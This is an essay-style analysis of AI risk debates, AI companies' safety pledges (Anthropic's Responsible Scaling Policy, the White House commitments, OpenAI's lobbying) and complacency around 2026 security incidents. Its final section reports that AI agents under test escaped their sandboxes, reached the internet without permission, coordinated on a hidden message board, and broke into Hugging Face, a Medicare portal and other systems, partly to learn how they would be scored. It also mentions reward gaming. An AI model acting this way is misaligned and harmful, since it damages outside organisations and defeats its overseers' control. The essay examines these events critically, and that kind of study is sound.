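Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test the distraction argument by setting out its premises. According to the argument as they reconstruct it, talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer those discussions towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

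They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. They also report that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. As with the newspaper, this does not show how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a side in this dispute.)

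On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Later events don't fully support either side. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including both its provisions on discrimination and its reporting duties for the most powerful models. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One makes developers of the most advanced models publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, and the other makes operators of companion chatbots prepare for users who talk about suicide. Newsom had meanwhile vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected to the burden on business, which was also one of his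 reasons for vetoing the earlier bill on catastrophic risks.

The critics have a better example in the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus was natural for an international meeting, and compare it to climate summits that concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. That may justify the choice, but present harms still got less attention there.

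The House of Lords took the opposite line. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

### Did anyone intend it?

Exxon's 1988 memo proposed emphasising uncertainty about the greenhouse effect. A similar document from an AI company would be useful evidence here, but Jecker and colleagues cite none. Their charge doesn't depend on one, because a conflict of interest can bias even a sincere person's judgment.

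Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would use talk of extinction as a distraction, because a company that tells legislators its technology may end the world is likely to face more regulation. A critic could reply that rules for future systems cost a company nothing today, so it can safely ask for them. Judging whether any company has done this requires examining its record of promises and lobbying, since the logic of the warnings can't settle the question.

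Company interests can also lead executives either to warn of extinction or to play down the risk. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on existential risk. If financial interest is a reason to distrust executives who warn of extinction, it is equally a reason to distrust those who call the warnings a distraction.

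### Is "distraction" a way of not answering?

If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, it could be right to prioritize that danger even if doing so took time away from other harms. A critic who calls this a distraction therefore has to explain why the danger deserves less attention than it gets.

Some critics do give reasons. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines the steps in the argument that self-improving AI leads to human extinction. Jecker and colleagues discuss the odds and note that forecasters have no accident statistics to work from. They also say it is inconsistent to want to halt AI because of its existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. They still ask readers to take the risk seriously, so it would be unfair to accuse them of avoiding the subject. The accusation better fits people who call the danger science fiction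 and offer no further argument.

Price thinks that dismissing the danger requires unusually strong support, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold could damage its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species, Price suggests something like the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

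One objection is that, by this principle, any sufficiently terrible story would deserve attention, however far-fetched. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI risks are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. This figure is an informed guess rather than a measured rate. It is a good reason to study the danger, but it does not determine how many of its ten days the committee should spend on that danger.

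Häggström also suggests psychological reasons why critics dismiss the risk. Some, he suggests, have opened so many talks with a remark about *The Terminator* that they have come to believe the whole subject is silly. Others, he thinks, see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and have trouble with a danger that would kill both. He calls these explanations speculative, and they are the weakest part of his essay. Although he first argues that the risk is real, he then speculates about why the critics believe what they do, much as *Nature* did with the scientists.

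Häggström's complaint about a quotation is easier to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped develop modern AI, said in 2023 that he thought being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention. According to Häggström, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the AI safety movement, quoted him without that addition. The omission matters because the missing words show that Hinton considered one threat more serious without dismissing the other.

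### Allies or rivals?

Häggström wants the two camps to unite against people who would let AI companies race ahead unhindered. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who do not want AI to kill them face the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control their systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields work on problems of transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. An inspector with the right to examine a model could check it for bias and dangerous capabilities at the same time.

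Some measures help with only one of the two problems. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but would do little to prevent extinction. According to Häggström, Torres objects on political grounds, expecting AI safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the extinction framing nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to the global South.

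The division between present harms and future risks has also become less clear. In 2024 Häggström proposed that people stop calling extinction a "long-term" risk, because many experts expected the decisive advances within a decade. The AI security incidents of 2026 blurred the division further. An AI system that escapes its operators' control and damages someone's computers is both a present harm and a small instance of what safety researchers warned about.

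A regulator who investigates such an incident is dealing with a present problem, but he may still be neglecting bias and working conditions, which are no more newsworthy than they were in 2023. If he assigns fifteen of his twenty inspectors to escaped software, someone refused a loan by a biased program can make much the same complaint as Jecker and colleagues, even though the danger the inspectors are investigating is real.

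## AI safety promises and the charge of hypocrisy

Because nobody can tell from an executive's warning about extinction whether he means it, a company's promises are better evidence. They have dates and wording that anyone can compare with what the company did next.

A company that breaks or drops a safety promise is not necessarily hypocritical. It may have changed its mind, given in to pressure, or acted all along on the belief that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. We would expect different conduct under each explanation.

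| Reading | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Hypocrisy | The company goes on claiming credit for the promise but ignores it when making decisions |
| Change of mind | It gives reasons that could persuade someone with nothing to gain, and stops claiming the credit |
| Weakness under pressure | It still accepts the standard, falls short when rivals or investors press it, and is embarrassed |
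| Consistent conduct in a race | It said early on that the promise depended on rivals, and it holds back when they do |

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

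The average company satisfied 53 per cent of them. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also scored above 70 per cent. Apple came last with four, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored nothing and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which does not fit the company scores it reports.)

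A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company may have kept the others without saying so. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many got them only because they made no models that produce either.

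All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology. We would expect this pattern if companies mainly kept the promises that suited them anyway, but Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the promises.

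These results are a better argument against the arrangement than against any one signatory. The companies received credit the day they signed, and the White House set up no way to check what they did afterwards. To prove hypocrisy, a critic would also have to show that a company claimed to be keeping a promise it was ignoring.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have certain protections in place if a model gained dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' capabilities advanced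 faster than the protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

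Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. Anthropic will hold back a very capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will also hold back its own until it can do the same.

The first promise means little in a close race, because two companies could both adopt it and neither would ever have to delay. The second resembles the stag hunt, since each company would be careful if it were sure that the others were, but the promise doesn't require any of them to go first.

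Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) adds that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company also cites an "anti-regulatory political climate" and a security standard that experts at RAND, a research institute, call impossible at present.

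Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy would have required a pause, possibly lasting years, once a model crossed the next thresholds. He says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed them. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he is describing, as an insider, how a burdensome rule can tempt people into unreasonable doubt.

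Suppose the town council had ruled that repairs must begin once its engineer called dam failure "probable". Councillors would have pressed her to write "possible" instead. Without the rule, she could have written what she thought, but they could have praised her honesty without making the repairs.

### Did the pledge ever bind?

The best evidence that Anthropic acted consistently is an escape clause in the old policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the clause's history. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it promised to press the American government to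 act.

A footnote had already made the pledge conditional well before 2026, but under that old policy Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them if its rivals tighten theirs, or if it is clearly ahead.

Many people had taken the pledge to be unconditional. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not follow the sirens. The critic argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that his own writing always mentioned escape clauses, and the critic accepts that he was clear. But Karnofsky also concedes in his post that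 people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

That concession is the most damaging part of the record. For more than two years, the company got credit for a firmer promise than it had made. Jordan and colleagues found in experiments that people tend to resent hypocrites for this kind of undeserved credit.

Hypocrisy also requires that the standard did not guide the company, and the evidence for that is weaker. Karnofsky says the policy got staff in many departments to build filters against questions about weapons, and he thinks they would have done this less well without it. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections without being sure its model needed them. Karnofsky has a personal stake in the company, since he is married to its president and, as one commenter points out, stands to become extremely rich when it sells shares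 to the public. But the protections exist regardless of his interests.

A hypocrite would also have had a reason to keep the pledge a little longer. Anthropic had not declared that any model had reached the level at which the policy would require a pause, so the company was still gaining goodwill from the promise. It chose to drop the promise publicly and accept the criticism.

The timing also allows a less flattering explanation. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The company kept the pledge while a pause was remote and dropped it as one became a realistic prospect, much as John Dashwood meant to give £3,000 until he had to think about paying it.

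The company's reasons also differ depending on who gives them. Karnofsky says the change was mainly about correcting design flaws. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky describes a change of mind and the other two describe pressure, but both could be true, since people at the same company can have different reasons.

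Weakness of will is the explanation that fits worst, because a weak-willed company would say that it still ought to pause alone and regretted that it couldn't, whereas Karnofsky writes that he is "affirmatively excited" about the new policy. On the public evidence, Anthropic believed it should not stop alone, learned that it disliked rigid promises, and found both conclusions convenient. This does not meet the definition of hypocrisy, but the company should have made clear much sooner that its pledge was not binding.

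Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to agree with it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment that nobody would keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many other outsiders decided Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them now regard every such promise by an AI company as worthless.

### The race argument

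Much of Anthropic's defence depends on the claim that stopping alone achieves little or does harm. An invented example shows how this could be true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent if a careful company is the first to build an extremely powerful system, and 10 per cent if a careless one is. As long as the careful company competes, it has an even chance of winning, so the overall risk is 7 per cent. If it drops out, the risk rises to 10 per cent.

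The careful company would have other reasons to stay. It can study the most capable models, which is hard to do from outside, and it can show legislators that safeguards are affordable. Its withdrawal also might not warn people effectively. Karnofsky thinks that while the evidence of danger is ambiguous, people would see a unilateral pause as a false alarm.

People who don't work for AI companies can find this plausible too. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an earlier forum post, accepts that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce risk significantly, but describes the effects of a pause in the West alone as more ambiguous, especially if computing hardware production continued.

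However, the argument leaves out the possibility that competition makes everyone hurry. If the careful company's presence in the race raises both risks by half, to 6 and 15 per cent, the overall risk is 10.5 per cent and the company would have done better to withdraw. The argument also leaves out the possibility that stopping leads to an agreement. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk to 1 per cent but is impossible while the company keeps racing. Stopping is then the better choice if it has more than a one-in-three chance of producing one.

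Nobody knows the real figures. Defenders of the race argument can reply that a company leading the race has more influence over any agreement than one that has left it. But a company that cites only the first calculation, which favors carrying on, is attending selectively to its rivals.

Anthropic's new policy does call for some agreement. It recommends that independent bodies judge the safety of all leading developers, and the promises in its appendix depend on what rivals do. Anthropic is more open to question on how hard it works for the agreement it recommends. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about individual emissions left people with a duty to press governments to act, and the race argument seems to imply a similar duty. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fall short of what its own reasoning requires, though they allow for the political climate.

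Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion go further. One objects that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as a given, when its chief executive helped create it by publicly dismissing a pause. That would make Anthropic like the patient who says he should have his lungs screened because he won't give up smoking. The comparison is only partly fair, since a company has much less control over a country's politics than a smoker has over his smoking. Another commenter replies that publishing risks and inviting outside reviewers is a way to build support for laws.

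Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he does not think of the race as a coordination problem. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, calls it a "collective action problem". The difference matters because if every company would prefer general restraint, they need a way to trust one another, but if some would rather race whatever happens, only a law can hold them back. Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

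How far ahead the leaders are also matters a great deal. An individual's emissions are a tiny share of the world's, but there are very few leading AI companies. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and the others will find it hard to catch up. If the third company were six months behind, the two leaders could agree to stop for five months without losing first place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he would like an extra year or two. A slowdown that long would have to include the companies behind the leaders and probably China.

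### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two require others to agree.

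Amodei opposed a pause in 2023. He says the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and compares studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 he was still arguing that democracies must move fast, though with care, to stay ahead of autocracies. He says he changed his position because, that summer, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without being asked to.

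A sincere change of mind usually has a datable cause, and this one has two. Karpf (2026) points to another possible cause in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and it had been telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A company in the lead has less to fear from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

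These facts do little to show which reading is right, because a company would prefer a slowdown that left it in front whether or not it was sincere about wanting one. Karpf's main question, whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, remains a good one even if Amodei is sincere.

Reuters reported that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", though the release still looks bad. He asked companies to take adequate time over safety, and the release does not show whether Anthropic did. Outsiders can rarely tell when a company has broken a standard like "adequate time". A limit on how much more computing power each new model may use, for example, would be much easier to check.

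Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work in 2026 after security incidents. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since the pauses were limited and followed security incidents. But they make it harder to argue that any company that stops alone, even briefly, will fall hopelessly behind.

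*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements, including independent audits and speed limits to keep AI from taking over all of its own development. Amodei has also made demands that would cost his industry money. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he opposes letting a federal law prevent states from going further in most areas and weakening companies' liability for harm. Such demands are better evidence of sincerity than a general call for caution, since a company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have little reason to make them.

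Amodei continued to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason involves a race. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, which would show how much his position depends on rivals. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still say no. If so, Amodei needs a much better argument that AI can be built safely, because he could no longer justify continuing by citing the behaviour of China or OpenAI.

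There is also some doubt about the one step Anthropic took alone. Amodei says the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes this but reports that AI companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, in order to protect trade secrets. If Anthropic kept telling the public that evaluators had such access, knowing that they did not, it would be lying. Mowshowitz's account is too general to show that Anthropic has done this. The evaluators could settle the matter by publishing a list of what they asked for and did not get.

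Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the September essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also endorsed it, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version leaves out most of what worried Amodei. AI that builds its successors does so inside a company, and the agents that attacked another company's systems escaped from an internal test, before any customer was involved. A company could agree to "pace the frontier" on Musk's terms and change very little, much as John Dashwood meant to keep only the letter of his promise.

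### OpenAI and regulation

Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) points out that Altman also leads the company that, in Chatonsky's view, is pushing the frontier most aggressively.

The statement did not ask anyone to stop building AI, so someone who accepts the race argument can sign it and keep building without contradicting himself. He still owes the public an effort to reduce the risk, which makes OpenAI's lobbying a better test of the hypocrisy charge than its releases.

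In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. In August 2024 it opposed the Californian bill on catastrophic risks, saying that Congress should make such rules, not individual states. The governor later vetoed the bill.

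Each of these positions has an honest explanation. A general-purpose model may be dangerous in some uses and harmless in most, and fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. A person could support licences for future systems while thinking current ones fairly safe. But a company that supports regulation in general while opposing the particular bills proposed gets a reputation for wanting rules and doesn't have to obey any.

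The two explanations imply different responses from OpenAI to a federal bill with duties as demanding as California's. If OpenAI supported the bill, its preference for federal rules would look sincere. If it raised a new objection to each such bill, it would resemble the council that first called the evidence too weak and then said it was too late for a repair. The record from 2023 and 2024 is suspicious, but two or three disputes are too few to show that the company does not act on its professed standard. A charge of false witness would require evidence closer to the Mobil documents.

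### Telling voters what they want to hear

Politicians had their own reasons to resist a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

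His supporters have serious arguments. If China does not slow down, American rules might give it the lead. Delay also postpones new medicines and economic growth, and rules written today may not suit next year's systems. Amodei accepts much of this. Wang and colleagues criticize voluntary commitments but grant that such commitments let companies try different ways of meeting a goal.

Whether Trump's vow never to stifle AI was pandering depends partly on who wanted to hear it. Most voters probably did not. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. The question did not mention losing to China, which might have changed some answers, and the survey took place more than a year before the incidents of 2026. But unless opinion had since reversed, the vow would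 have pleased investors and technology companies more than the average voter.

The accord is easier to see as an attempt to please the public. It seems to offer safety without slower progress, higher costs or a new regulator, which is close to the something-for-nothing scheme in the epigraph to Gardiner's paper. But someone who sincerely thought that regulation would lose the race, and still wanted companies to take more care, might propose the same thing. Trump's public statements alone cannot show that he was pandering. That would require evidence that he adjusted his account of the risks to suit his listeners, for example by publicly repeating an assurance that his own advisers had told him was wrong.

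People other than politicians may also pander, and not always in favour of speed. Alberto describes Altman responding indirectly to Trump's refusal by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. If Altman was seriously trying to persuade him, he was appealing to what Trump would like to hear to promote a policy that might protect other people.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, was no more receptive, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. The accusation would suit a patriotic readership, but it has some basis. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development includes restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He may be right that democracies need their lead in order to slow down safely. But Beijing is bound to see the proposal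 as part of the race if it requires both sides to be careful while one stays ahead.

The American accord could still turn out better than the 2023 commitments because it provides for auditors, but that depends on what the auditors are allowed to publish. If their reports stay private, voters will know roughly as little about what the companies do as Wang and colleagues could find out about the security of model weights.

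## Complacency and the AI security incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI systems broke into real computers while their makers were training or testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic then published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong, including warnings their own staff had seen. Complacency normally leaves little written evidence, because people who are at ease rarely write down why. These accounts make it possible to look for it in a recent case.

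### Leaving judgment to machines

In *The perfect technological storm* (2024), the philosopher Marten Kaas had already warned of complacency about AI, using the same image as Gardiner for a different danger. He starts from Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning, the calculation at which machines excel, and judgment, which requires ethical commitment. Kaas argues that three problems together can lull people into moral complacency, a state in which they give up responsibility for decisions that involve AI. People can't see how the machine reached its answer, they trust it more than they should (automation bias), and nobody is sure who is responsible for the result.

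Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide the order in which patients see a doctor, and it puts a man with chest pain ninth. The nurse can't tell why, but she doesn't move him up. The program is usually right, and if it is wrong this time, she, the hospital and the software company can each blame the other two.

The nurse's complacency concerns a decision in front of her, whereas the town council was complacent about a dam that would fail in sixty years. A person can have one kind of complacency without the other. The nurse may lie awake worrying that AI will destroy humanity and still accept the program's list every morning. An engineer who checks everything a program tells him may never have thought about the longer-term danger.

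Kaas's moral complacency is closer to unwarranted deference, in this case to a machine. But his third problem goes beyond deference, because the nurse doesn't have to believe that the program is right, only that the decision is no longer hers.

### The incidents

The companies were working with AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The break-ins overlapped, and the agents' makers did not discover them in the order they happened.

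| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models takes place unnoticed |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal unnoticed |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing its network, and they let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds a more serious breach of its own systems, makes repairs and resumes testing |
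| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI traces it to its own agents and says so |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic searches its records, finds the three break-ins and discloses them |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal and reached non-public figures. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

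OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test would be scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

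The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed also happened during tests of hacking ability, in an environment supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but they did. While looking for fictional targets, the models entered the systems of three real organisations. In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

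Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Was OpenAI complacent before the attack?

People can fairly be accused of complacency only if they had a warning, did not take an easy precaution, and were confident without good reason. A missed precaution alone is not enough, because sometimes nobody could reasonably have thought of it.

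OpenAI had at least three warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board and moving through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a service on its network. It took the service offline and closed the gaps it knew about. Its cybersecurity tests were running again on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out.

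OpenAI has conceded part of the charge, in two accounts published on the same day. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which admits only that an earlier response was possible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, uses "should" instead of "could", which admits a fault.

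Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. The staff on call knew only that another alert had arrived, not that a disaster would follow. Ajeya Cotra, whose job is to think about such risks and who helped investigate the attack, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If she did not expect it, an engineer on a Saturday shift can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing that 700 agents would attack another company.

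But the staff didn't need to picture that. Suppose, using invented figures, that halting the test to investigate properly would have cost $50,000 and a break-in at another company would have cost $20 million. Halting would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 400. For an ordinary alert, the chance might well be lower than that, but the staff had already traced this one to agents using channels they were not supposed to have.

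Halting that test might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a later set of tests. The sighting in May probably mattered more. OpenAI notes in the technical report that the agents behind the new message board had been trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. An investigation in May might have led OpenAI to close both before the models learned to use them.

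OpenAI had also built systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble. It used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This claim deserves some skepticism, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the attack, which makes them more likely to detect that particular attack.

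Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off other safeguards during the tests, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only observes the model.

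OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment in which the agents ran. That was a reasonable basis for confidence in the environment at the start of May, but a much weaker one by the end of the month, and it provided almost none after 5 July.

It is less clear that any one person was complacent. The team that saw the message board in May was not in charge of the response in July, and OpenAI says that the leaders of that response did not realize that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Those leaders resemble the conscientious councillor who voted against repairing the dam because a colleague had hidden the photographs. In their case, though, nobody seems to have hidden anything, and the people who each had part of the information did not put it together.

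Two of Kaas's three problems fit this case well. Nobody can read everything that tens of thousands of agents do, and nobody was clearly responsible for deciding what their behaviour meant. The third problem, automation bias, fits badly, because on 27 June the machine raised the alarm and people decided that the test could continue.

Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on the week of the attack. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own investigation. OpenAI's admissions are easier to believe because they embarrass the company, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other warnings. On the available evidence, the decision of 27 June comes closest to complacency in any of these cases.

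### Anthropic's unchecked assumption

Anthropic is harder to call complacent, because it was alarmed about security before the first break-in. In early April it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Also in April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them. The company writes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run with outside firms.

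Before the tests began, somebody could easily have checked whether the machines could reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that they could, because of a misunderstanding between the two. Believing a contractor about its own equipment, though normally sensible, was risky here because Anthropic had no second line of defence. It says it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment alone.

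Searching the records was also quick. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. It could have run the same search in May. But the search covered 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic knew what to look for only because OpenAI had just described its own case.

Anthropic had only general warnings. In February it had discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards, so it knew that its models would sometimes cheat, but cheating on a test is very different from breaking into a stranger's computer. METR had recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but METR's report may have appeared too late to affect tests in April.

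A specific warning is therefore missing, and people were confident about one detail that nobody checked. Inattention explains this about as well as complacency does. A householder who fits new locks to the front door but takes the builder's word that the back door is shut has been careless about one door while still taking the risk of burglary seriously.

Some of the company's later findings look worse. Automated checks had correctly flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers overruled them, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. People at OpenAI also overruled an automated system that was correct. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, which suggests overwork as much as complacency.

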